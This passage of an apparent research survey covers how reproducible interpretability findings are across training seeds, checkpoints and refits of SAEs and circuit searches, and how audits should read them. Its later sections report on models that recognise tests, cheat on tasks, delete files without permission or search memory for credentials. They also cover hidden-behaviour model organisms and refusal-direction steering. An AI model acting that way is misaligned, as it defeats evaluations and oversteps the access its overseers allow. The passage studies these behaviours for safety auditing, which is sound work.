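Even after aligning the timing, a researcher has to decide what should match. The table applies Trott's five kinds of correspondence to the previous-token heads in Pythia.

| Kind of correspondence | What the two mechanisms share | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What they do | Attention patterns match, but effects on the output were not tested |
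| Developmental | When they form | Strong match, mostly between steps 512 and 2,000 |
| Positional | Which layer they occupy | Limited match |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | Not tested |
| Configurational | Which region of weight space they occupy | Not tested |

Trott requires two mechanisms to share at least a function before calling them the same. Other kinds of similarity can strengthen the case, and a mismatch in one of them may also be informative. For example, previous-token heads formed slightly earlier in larger models and attended more strongly to the preceding token.

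The heads developed similarly across training runs, though the match is less striking than the correlations make it look. The curves of attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes, but any two curves that stay low for the first ten or so checkpoints and high for the rest will correlate strongly. The heads also formed within a narrow range of steps, which is better evidence of similar development.

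Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar pattern in heads that help with ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", the word that shows the lamb is food. Across nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most strongly was in layer 3 in about half the runs and layer 4 in the rest. A claim that the head is in layer 3 would therefore be wrong for about half of new runs, though most would have such a head in one of the two layers.

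How heads divide a task can also change within a run. In the original model, two layer-3 heads attended to the clarifying word. At step 2,000, removing both did much more damage to that layer's representation of word meanings than removing either alone. By the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

A direction is harder to compare across runs than a function, because each run has its own coordinates. In linear networks trained from small weights, the right rotation would map a direction from one run to another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, using 11 released chat models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion weights.

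For each pair of models, Armstrong and colleagues ran the same unlabeled prompts through both and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then took a refusal direction from the first model, the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and applied the map to it. Adding the second model's own refusal direction to its activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and they measured how much of this effect the mapped direction reproduced.

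| Prompts used to fit the map | Share of the refusal effect reproduced |
|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics problems only | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% |

Random directions reproduced at most 1 percent. A direction for recognizing correct answers and a sentiment probe also transferred well once the map was trained on suitable prompts.

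The 54 percent result, from the map fitted to ordinary questions, is the more informative one. A map fitted to harmful and harmless requests can capture where the second model represents each kind, and the difference between those two locations is the refusal direction. This makes near-perfect transfer much less surprising. The second model's own direction, recomputed from 16 prompts of each kind, reached 97 percent. Ordinary questions contain much less of this information, so the partial success of the map fitted to them suggests that the models organize some information in similar ways.

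Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Syed in which directions for misaligned behavior, transferred across four model families, changed behavior about as much as random directions did. They attribute some earlier failures to fitting maps on too narrow a range of prompts, and show that a map fitted on one subject usually fails on others.

These results come from different released models, not repeated runs of one recipe. Two runs that differ only in seed have more in common than models from two families, so directions should transfer at least as easily between them, but Armstrong and colleagues did not test this. They also left SAE features and circuits for later work. They used a model as a target only if its own direction worked, and excluded Mistral-7B as a target for refusal because it refused only 9 percent of harmful requests to begin with. The successes are therefore weak evidence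 about runs that never acquire a mechanism, such as those in the low groups that Zhao and colleagues found.

### From small runs to frontier models

The largest PolyPythias model has 410 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as the largest models Armstrong and colleagues used. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten runs with a 7-billion-weight architecture, but the checkpoints from those runs are not public. No comparable public set exists for a frontier model, so any claim about how much such models vary with the seed is an extrapolation.

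Some trends suggest that larger models vary less between seeds. Larger Pythia models learned simple abilities earlier and more reliably, and their predictions became more alike late in training. But the only two outliers were among the largest PolyPythias models. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues also suggest that seeds matter most for abilities a model is only just large enough to learn. For a 14-million-weight model, repeating a string of numbers can be such an ability. A frontier model will learn that every time, but it may learn some much harder abilities in only some runs.

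## How much of the variation comes from the tool itself

To compare SAEs from different checkpoints or runs, researchers need to know what share of features recur when they refit an SAE to the same checkpoint. Circuit searches need a similar baseline because their results depend on the researcher's prompts and settings. Linear probes vary less because the usual fitting methods have a single best solution for a given set of examples.

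### Refitting a sparse autoencoder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random seed for the SAE's starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features.

The features of an SAE are in arbitrary order, so counting the features two SAEs share requires a matching rule. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines which activations switch it on, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of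 at least 0.7 in each case.

With SAE dictionaries of 32,768 entries on a layer of Pythia-160M, the overlap was 42 percent. It fell as the dictionary grew or as more features were active per token, and rose with longer SAE training. When Paulo and Belrose fitted nine SAEs to that layer, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would fire. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary pointed in a nearly unrelated direction and fired on small groups of characters inside longer words. So a feature may not recur in another dictionary even if its label is good.

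The amount of overlap also depends on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Older ReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty, called L1, on the total activation of their features. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between L1-trained SAEs than between TopK ones, even when the two types had similar numbers of active features.

### Why published figures disagree

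*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) fitted 96 TopK SAEs to a middle layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE recurred in another about 75 percent of the time. The paper matched features by decoder direction alone, which is a looser rule, and used a smaller dictionary on a different model.

They also found that L1-trained SAEs were more repeatable than TopK SAEs but described the activations less accurately. With about 60 active features per token, 81 percent of the features in an L1-trained SAE recurred in at least 95 percent of refits, compared with 52 percent for TopK. The L1-trained SAE explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, while the TopK SAE explained 89 percent.

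*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking, with TopK SAEs among the most consistent on Pythia-160M. Their score of 0.80 is the average similarity of matched pairs, not the share of features that recur. If 70 percent of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though three features in ten had no close counterpart. Features that rarely fire also lower the average, and the L1-trained SAEs in the study had more of them. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that made each type of SAE most consistent, which could have changed the ranking.

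In their TopK SAEs, similarity also varied with how often a feature fired, which a single overall figure doesn't show. The rarest features, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones.

Very small dictionaries are much more repeatable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE with only 15 entries to sort a reasoning model's sentences into types. Across five fits of this SAE, an average of 93.3 percent of the features matched.

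| Study | Model and dictionary size | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Share matched on encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Share matched on encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Average chance of recurring, decoder only | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average similarity of matched pairs | 0.80 |
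| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B, 15 | Share of pairs with similarity above 0.7 | 93.3% |

Researchers have to measure refit overlap on their own model, with their own dictionary size and matching rule, rather than take a figure from this table. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a strict and a looser share, which makes its results easier to compare with those of other studies.

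### Single features and the regions they cover

Low overlap matters less if the features that fail to recur are unimportant, or if they describe the same thing differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence for both. About 10 percent of the features in their main setup recurred in at most 5 percent of refits. These unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. The team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for their firing less often, but removing the stable ones still damaged the model's predictions much more.

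The unstable features of different SAEs also covered similar regions of activation space. If some activations lie in a plane, any two directions in it that aren't parallel can be combined to describe every point, so two SAEs may learn different directions and still describe the same plane. This resembles the arbitrary rotation of hidden units in linear networks.

To test this idea, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane recurred in only about a quarter of refits. A shared plane can therefore cause instability, but the experiment doesn't show that it causes all the instability in language models. In GPT-2, the unstable features covered a region much larger than a plane, with an effective number of dimensions about 60 percent of the layer's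 total. Two regions of that size would overlap a good deal by chance.

Barez and colleagues similarly report that broad clusters of related features may be more consistent than individual features. If so, a researcher who refits the tool might again find that a layer represents legal citations, even if no single feature for Supreme Court citations reappears.

Refitting can also reveal what labels alone would miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted SAEs to a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but automatic labels could still score highly. Refit overlap may therefore be much lower at very early checkpoints than at later ones.

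### A circuit is an estimate from a sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat a circuit like an opinion poll result, which would change somewhat with a new sample. A typical search scores each edge (a connection from one component to a later one) by how much the output changes when that edge carries activations from an altered prompt. It then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Patching each edge separately is slow, so most methods estimate the effects from gradients.

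Before averaging, the scores vary widely from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. For the gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The team then used bootstrapping: they drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again with each. They measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across several models and tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges with that overlap share about 72 edges.

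The average combines very different results. For matching verbs to subjects in GPT-2 small, every resample gave the same circuit. For choosing a later year in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the overlap was only 0.33. On the other two tasks, the circuits from the Llama models gave a different answer from the full model on 66 to 80 percent of inputs, so their instability is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that do match the full model.

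In a further test, Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small while varying the search method, the averaging, the type of intervention and the pruning as well as the prompts. Of 32,491 possible edges, the searches selected 464 at least once, and only 7 appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits. (The paper's list of the most frequent edges has only four above 80 percent, so the core may be even smaller.)

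The same numbers also show considerable agreement between searches. A random selection of 330 circuits of 50 edges each would have included about 13,000 different edges. The circuits that the searches found were concentrated in the same small part of the network, but varied much more in which edges they included.

### Different settings, different conclusions

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about the same model. The model was again GPT-2 small, and its task was to identify which of two people received something. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published tools, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the study's rules. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

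Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement was that the circuit is in early layers, and the second most common was that it is in late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent.

That overlap exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Even if a 10-edge circuit lay entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their overlap would be only 0.1 percent. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1 percent. The rate for random circuits of the same sizes was 38.2 percent, so the searches found something real, but analysts would still often disagree about where it was.

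Holding the seed, which selected the prompts, fixed would have reduced the disagreement only from 73.2 to 73.1 percent, while holding the evaluation metric fixed would have reduced it to 59.4 percent. Someone who repeats a search only with new prompts could therefore badly underestimate how much the result depends on the method.

One objection is that different circuits might carry out the same computation. Mahale tested this by checking whether the circuits got the same examples right, and found that they agreed hardly more than their accuracies alone would predict. This is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems. The smallest circuits got only about half the examples right, so they explained little of the behavior. The largest got about 95 percent right and agreed on about 92 percent of examples. They differed mainly in their rare mistakes, so they could still share a main mechanism.

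### When several explanations are correct

More data would make a noisy search more repeatable, but it would not help if several explanations fit the model equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

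A search of every possible circuit in the network found 85 that reproduced its behavior perfectly. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Because the search was exhaustive, this variety did not come from sampling, and repeating the search would not have narrowed the results to one answer.

The number of explanations rose steeply with the network's width and fell when the network had to learn several functions at once. Language models are very wide but also learn a great many things, so these toy results don't show how severe the problem is for them. The 2026 paper adds that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, since noise could also cause them.

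Méloux and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that having several explanations may be acceptable if each one lets people predict or control the model. But it complicates comparisons over time, because a search might return one explanation at the first checkpoint and a different one at the second, even though both were valid at both checkpoints. To rule this out, a researcher has to test the old explanation on the new weights.

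### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making circuits more repeatable. The method deletes random examples from the dataset, searches for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only the components that appear in nearly all the resulting circuits.

In return, it gives a mathematical guarantee with 99.9 percent confidence. Nobody could change the certified components by adding, removing or replacing up to r examples, where

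r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋.

Here p is the chance of deleting each example, τ is the share of searches that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the main image experiments, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. The formula gives 1.17 before rounding, so the guarantee covered a change to one image. In GPT-2 small, with a much higher p, it covered up to 59 changes.

Certified circuits from 40 repeats of the procedure overlapped by 0.973 on average. The repeats used the same network, images and search method, and differed only in their random deletions. Each repeat combined 1,000 searches, so we should expect high overlap. This result comes from image classifiers, not language models.

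If a component is certified as part of the circuit at one checkpoint and as outside it at another, a few unusual prompts are very unlikely to explain the difference. But a certificate for one checkpoint doesn't cover a later checkpoint, a different training seed or another search method. It also doesn't show that the circuit is complete, though Anani and colleagues warn that readers might think it does.

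### Reading a difference between two checkpoints

Suppose dictionaries refit at the same checkpoint share 30 percent of their features, while dictionaries from two different checkpoints share 25 percent. Only the five-percentage-point difference can be evidence that the model changed.

The refit overlap may differ between checkpoints. If it is 20 percent at the first and 40 percent at the second, it still averages 30 percent, but a 25 percent overlap between the two checkpoints is hard to interpret, because the first may have fewer features that the tool can recover reliably.

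The gap could also be noise. With five dictionaries from each checkpoint, a researcher can calculate the average overlap within and between the two groups, then shuffle the ten dictionaries into new groups and calculate the gap again. There are 126 ways to divide ten dictionaries into two groups of five, so the true division would give the largest gap by chance only 0.8 percent of the time. With two dictionaries from each checkpoint, there are only three possible divisions, and the true one would give the largest gap by chance a third of the time. Getting below 5 percent takes at least four dictionaries from each checkpoint.

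Claims about a single feature need their own baseline. A feature that recurs in 75 percent of refits has a 25 percent chance of being missing from one new dictionary and a 0.1 percent chance of being missing from all five. For a feature that recurs in 30 percent of refits, the chance of being missing from all five is 17 percent, so its absence means little. Even if every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 recurred in 75 percent of refits, about 16 would seem to vanish by chance.

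### A design that separates the tool from the model

A study that fits several SAEs at each of several checkpoints, in several training runs, allows three comparisons.

| Dictionaries compared | Possible sources of a difference |
|---|---|
| Same run, same checkpoint | The tool |
| Same run, different checkpoints | The tool and further training |
| Different runs, same stage | The tool and the training seed |

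Researchers need to use the same rule to match features between refits of the tool on one checkpoint, between checkpoints, and between training runs. Comparing feature directions works within one checkpoint, but a feature's direction can change during training without its meaning changing, and each run has its own coordinates. Matching features that fire on the same text avoids both problems, provided that the researcher also uses this rule to measure the overlap between refits.

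Extra refits can't replace extra runs. Suppose a measurement varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points and between refits with a standard deviation of 6. For R runs with m refits each, the standard error of the average is

√(4²/R + 6²/(Rm)).

Fitting 20 SAEs to one training run gives a standard error of 4.2 points, while fitting four to each of five runs gives 2.2. Suites such as PolyPythias make the second option possible for small models.

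A shared dictionary, such as a crosscoder, avoids this matching across checkpoints, but it also starts from random weights, so researchers should refit it too. They could also build each checkpoint's dictionary from features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, kept the most repeatable ones and trained the new dictionary briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but they tried this only with SAEs from the same checkpoint.

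For circuits, the equivalent of a refit is a new search with resampled prompts. Researchers should use the same search method, metric and circuit size at both checkpoints, then repeat the comparison with a few other reasonable settings. Edges are easy to compare within a run because each attention head keeps its place in the network, but to compare edges between runs, researchers first have to work out which heads correspond.

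The last step is to test causally whatever appears to have changed. If one group of features seems to have replaced another, the researcher can remove each group at both checkpoints and compare the effects with those of removing random features that fire equally often. For a circuit, the researcher can run only the edges found at the first checkpoint, using the second checkpoint's weights. If the old circuit reproduces the behavior as well as the newly found one, the search has found a second explanation and the first still holds.

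## What an audit of one checkpoint can support

Even when repeated fits and searches agree, they describe only one set of weights. Suppose an auditor finds a feature in a chatbot that fires when a request looks like a test and shows that suppressing the feature makes harmful answers more common. The table lists four claims the auditor might make and the evidence each would need.

| Subject of the claim | Example | Evidence needed |
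|---|---|---|
| These exact weights | Suppressing the feature makes this model give more harmful answers | Interventions on the released weights, with prompts like those users send |
| Later checkpoints of the same run | The feature will have the same effect after the next update | The same interventions on the later weights |
| A retrained model | A new run of the same recipe will have the feature too | Audits of other runs, compared at the same stage |
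| What the training process tends to produce | Training on artificial tests makes models more sensitive to tests | Several runs with the suspected cause and several without it |

An audit of one run gives little evidence about what other runs would produce. If a training recipe produced a feature in only 5 percent of runs, an auditor who studied one run would have a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one positive run therefore rules out only rates below 5 percent. Three positive runs out of three rule out rates below 37 percent, and ten out of ten rule out rates below 74 percent. To show that at least 95 percent of runs have the feature, an auditor would need 59 positive runs in a row. Training a frontier model that many times is hardly feasible, so auditors have to rely partly on smaller models and on similar findings in related models.

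### The case for auditing only the released weights

Training history can affect a released model's behavior only through the released weights, so a complete analysis of those weights would make the history unnecessary. Other checkpoints can also mislead an auditor. Someone who studied a small transformer at the peak of its in-context learning would have described a circuit that later disappeared. Studying ten other checkpoints also takes time that the auditor could use to test the released one on more prompts.

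This defence works for claims about the released weights, as long as the audit is thorough. Real audits cover a limited set of prompts and tools, so knowing the training history can help auditors decide where to look.

The defence is weaker when training continues. Developers update their models, and anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Further training starts from all the weights, including those that hardly affect the output now. In the linear networks, a pattern too weak for ablation to detect could still be the next one the network learned. An auditor who measures only what the model currently does may miss something that determines how it will change.

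### Comparing snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Some developers already compare checkpoints. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the company's tests on that model, compares the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. For this comparison, the researchers used one SAE fitted to a middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, after checking that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots.

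For each set of test prompts, they ranked the features by how much their average activation had changed. A feature for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other on tests for research sabotage and on "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to act badly. It ranked third on tests involving financial crime and fifth on those involving blackmail. On the honeypots, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the rise could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested. Feature activations hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining.

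Using the same SAE for both snapshots avoids the problem of low refit overlap, but the SAE could miss a feature that was absent from the snapshot it was fitted to. A feature's activation could also rise because the network's representation had turned towards the SAE's fixed direction. Stable reconstruction makes a general shift of this kind less likely, but it can't rule out a shift in a single feature.

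The final model took no misaligned actions on 100 honeypot prompts, but it said in more than 80 percent of its responses that it seemed to be in a test. When the researchers suppressed features and directions related to fake or fictional content, the model generally behaved unethically more often. Anthropic concluded that the rise in the fake-content feature was probably part of the reason misaligned behavior on these tests had fallen during post-training. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios used in training, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations.

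The researchers also tested whether the features predicted behavior without any intervention. A reliable analysis wasn't possible with the final model because too many of its responses mentioned being tested, so they used 1,000 responses from the early snapshot. Among the responses that did not mention being tested, the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned.

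The conclusion therefore combines evidence from two sets of weights. It depends on the fake-content feature's effect staying much the same throughout post-training. The researchers could test this directly by suppressing the feature in the early snapshot as well.

### When a feature's effect changes during training

Anthropic's research on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives some reason to doubt that features keep the same effect. The researchers studied how post-training had affected misaligned actions such as cheating on a task or deleting files without permission. They took transcripts in which a post-trained model had done something misaligned, cut each one off just before the action, and had both the pretrained base model and the final post-trained model continue from there.

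Cheating on tasks and overeager actions increased most from the base model to the final one. Deception or concealment and destructive actions decreased modestly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the base model had to continue text that a post-trained model had begun, and that text may already have leaned towards misconduct. The researchers had also chosen transcripts in which a post-trained model misbehaved. This choice probably favors finding an increase, so the decreases are somewhat more convincing.

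The researchers then looked for internal changes that could explain these results, with little success. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. They also found no clear correlation between the effect of steering with a feature and the change in its activation.

A feature's activation can rise while its effect on behavior falls. Suppose its average activation triples from 1 to 3, but each unit of activation now lowers the rate of harmful actions by 1 percentage point instead of 6. The feature's total effect has fallen from 6 points to 3. An auditor who saw only the higher activation would wrongly conclude that the feature had become more important.

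Even within one checkpoint, a feature's effect on behavior can change direction as its activation increases. In one transcript, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials after finding that it lacked the ones it needed. Suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Moderately amplifying the feature also reduced the search for credentials, because the model refused more often. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misaligned action more likely, and only stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that such features encode both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative judgment of it. An auditor would need to know how active the feature already was to predict the effect of changing its activation.

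Searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the misaligned actions was sometimes more successful. The researchers found training examples that had specifically reinforced similar behavior. These examples are evidence about what the training process produces, and a training run without them would test whether they contributed to the misaligned actions.

### Which snapshot a result describes

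Interpretability findings in a system card may not come from the released model. Anthropic ran its main interpretability analyses of Mythos Preview on various early versions and warned that the behaviors might not be fully representative of the final version. It believed that overly aggressive actions had become much rarer and less severe in the final version. The findings could still be correct for the versions studied, but a reader can't assume that each feature had the same effect in the released weights.

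Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company takes snapshots throughout training and evaluates the final ones unless it specifies otherwise. The two products have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. A finding about the network's features therefore applies to both, but a test of how often users receive dangerous information may not.

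Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the opening section of the new system card and earlier ones, so the same rule about snapshots probably applies. The rule is useful, but for each exception a reader also needs to know which snapshot the researchers used and how much training followed.

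Similar findings in separately trained models provide some evidence about what a training process tends to produce. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, like Mythos Preview before it, represented reckless or destructive actions as transgressive while taking them. In Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, which fits the earlier results for Sonnet 4.5. These findings suggest that the company's methods often produce such representations. But its models probably share much of their training, and the findings don't show that the same features or circuits recur.

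### The same behavior, trained in different ways

Researchers can study the effect of the training process more directly with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden behavior. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk into the models in seven ways, adjusting the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. They tested whether four interpretability tools could detect it.

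The results depended heavily on the training method. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in models trained directly to have it, but only 16.3 percent of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The quirks also tended to be harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues built them into the model's original post-training instead of adding them afterwards. Building them in during post-training is probably closer to how unwanted behavior arises in practice.

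The quirk was also harder to find when the team generated synthetic submarine examples instead of adapting existing ones, although the models showed it just as often. Changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods made a quirk easiest to detect.

The team trained the cake models with three data orders, and the tools' scores were nearly all close together. But the tools generally did badly on this quirk, which left the scores little room to vary. Training also started from the same pretrained model for all three orders, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a new pretraining seed, which can change where attention heads form and which abilities a model acquires.

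These results matter most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a tool detects a hidden behavior in 90 percent of model organisms made by one method, but would detect the same behavior only 20 percent of the time when it arose in ordinary post-training. A negative result on a released model would then be weak evidence that the behavior is absent, and an auditor who relied on the 90 percent rate would give it too much weight. If the behavior had a 10 percent chance of being present before the audit, and the tool gave no false alarms, a negative result would lower that chance to about 1 percent at the 90 percent detection rate, but only to about 8 percent at the 20 percent rate.

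The tools generally did better when they could compare a model organism with the model it came from. Szablewski and colleagues note that many frontier models have no natural reference model. A developer that saves its checkpoints can use those for comparison, but an outside auditor may not have access to them.

### What the base model reveals

Comparing a checkpoint's weights with the base model's can provide evidence without running either model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method for examining models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. TRACE subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and compares the difference with the weight changes in reference models.

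To make the references, the team fine-tuned copies of the same base model on only one kind of answer: harmful answers, refusals, or answers to ordinary questions. They averaged the weight changes for the harmful references to get μ_C. They did the same for the refusal and ordinary references and combined those averages equally to get μ_N. TRACE then finds the nonnegative numbers γ_C and γ_N for which

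γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

comes closest to the new model's change in weights. The score is γ_C/(γ_C + γ_N), apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the best fit has γ_C = 0.2 and γ_N = 0.6, the score is 0.25.

Bao and colleagues tested this on 760 checkpoints from four base models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Within each group, the scores ranked the checkpoints almost perfectly by the share of harmful examples in their training data (rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992). The team also trained pairs of models on the same harmful prompts, with helpful answers for one model and refusals for the other. The models trained on helpful answers scored much higher, so the method responds to the answers a model learned to give, not just to harmful prompts in its training data.

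TRACE could warn an auditor about harmful fine-tuning that the chosen test prompts failed to reveal. It requires a trusted copy of the base model and reference models fine-tuned from it, although four to eight references of each kind were usually enough. Most test models had also trained on very little data, with only 100 examples and 100 training steps each in the main experiment. A frontier model's post-training is far longer and more varied, so its weight changes may be harder to separate.

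The method provides evidence about how a model was trained, and its scores tended to be higher when attacks on the model succeeded more often. It doesn't identify the features or circuits that produce harmful answers. An auditor could use it to decide which checkpoints to study more closely, then test the mechanisms by intervention.

### Two histories behind the same refusals

Two checkpoints can pass the same behavioral tests and still react differently to further training. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) created such pairs from Qwen1.5 models with about 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. Both models in each pair received the same safety training, but one was first trained on 1,000 harmful examples. After the safety training, attacks on either model almost never succeeded.

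The team then looked for dangerous concepts behind the refusals. They used a Jacobian lens, which converts activations from an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words, and kept the top 20 words at each of four positions in a response. A language model judged whether each word named a harmful goal or a means of achieving one, such as "phishing" in a request about deceiving someone, without being told which checkpoint the word came from.

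At all three sizes, models with harmful training in their past had more of these words on average. The difference was small, even in the 4-billion-weight model, where it was largest at an average of 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. It was clearest in the middle and later layers.

When Yang and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same new harmful training, attack success initially rose more in those with the harmful history. An auditor who had tested only refusals beforehand would have missed this difference, but could still have correctly reported that both kinds refused the tested requests.

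It is less clear how much the lens adds. Earlier harmful training could have caused the extra words and the greater susceptibility separately. To help test whether one leads to the other, researchers could remove the dangerous concepts before the new training and check whether the models become less susceptible. An auditor with only one checkpoint would also need to know what word count to expect from a model without harmful training.

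The training history evidently affected the final weights, which is consistent with the principle behind auditing only the released model. But in practice, an auditor who knew about the harmful training would have had a reason to test how the model responds to more harmful training.

### Why fine-tuning differs from training from scratch

The theory of plateaus mostly assumes that training starts from small random weights. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already represent many patterns, which can change the speed and order of learning.

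In the two-layer linear network, a mode of strength a with target s changes at the rate 2a(s − a) when τ = 1. If fine-tuning raises the target of a fully learned mode from 3 to 4, the mode starts changing at a rate of 6, so there is no plateau. A new mode with a target of 4 that starts at 0.001 initially changes at a rate of only 0.008 and doesn't reach half strength until about t = 1.04. Fine-tuning might therefore adjust existing abilities quickly but still take a long time to add new ones.

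Strong modes also aren't always learned first. If a mode with target 1 already has strength 0.2, it reaches half its target at about t = 0.69, before the new mode with target 4 reaches half of its own. The order depends on the modes' strengths after pretraining as well as on the fine-tuning data.

The same equation gives a possible reason why earlier training could matter after a model has apparently unlearned something. If the target drops to zero, the strength follows

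a(t) = a₀/(1 + 2a₀t).

A mode that starts at 4 falls to 0.04 by about t = 12.4, and removing it then would hardly affect the output. If later training sets the target back to 4, the mode reaches half strength after 0.57 time units, compared with 1.04 for a mode that starts at 0.001. This faster recovery resembles the faster return of harmful behavior in the Qwen models, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism is responsible. Language models are nonlinear, and safety training may suppress a behavior by adding something new instead of weakening what was there.

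Some fine-tuning methods also avoid starting near a saddle. LoRA, a common one, leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two small matrices, BA. It usually starts with B at zero and A at ordinary random values. In the two-weight network, this is like starting with one weight at 0 and the other at 1. The product is zero, but the first weight immediately starts growing at a rate of 1, without the slow start you get when both weights are tiny.

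Repeated fine-tuning runs should be easier to compare when they start from the same trained model, because they inherit the same hidden units and directions. This may help explain why data order mattered so little in the model organisms. The shared starting point would not make it easier to compare the original model with one pretrained again from scratch.

Fine-tuning can still produce plateaus, as it did in Ootani's arithmetic runs. Its outcome can also vary between runs, as Zhao and colleagues found with their partly reset Qwen2.5 models.

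There is much less evidence about whether internal features change abruptly during fine-tuning. The comparisons for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview each used two endpoints, so they can't distinguish a steady change from a sudden one. TRACE found a smooth ordering across models with different proportions of harmful data, not across successive steps of one run. Yang and colleagues tracked behavior as they added harmful examples, but their main comparison of internal concepts used the models before that training.

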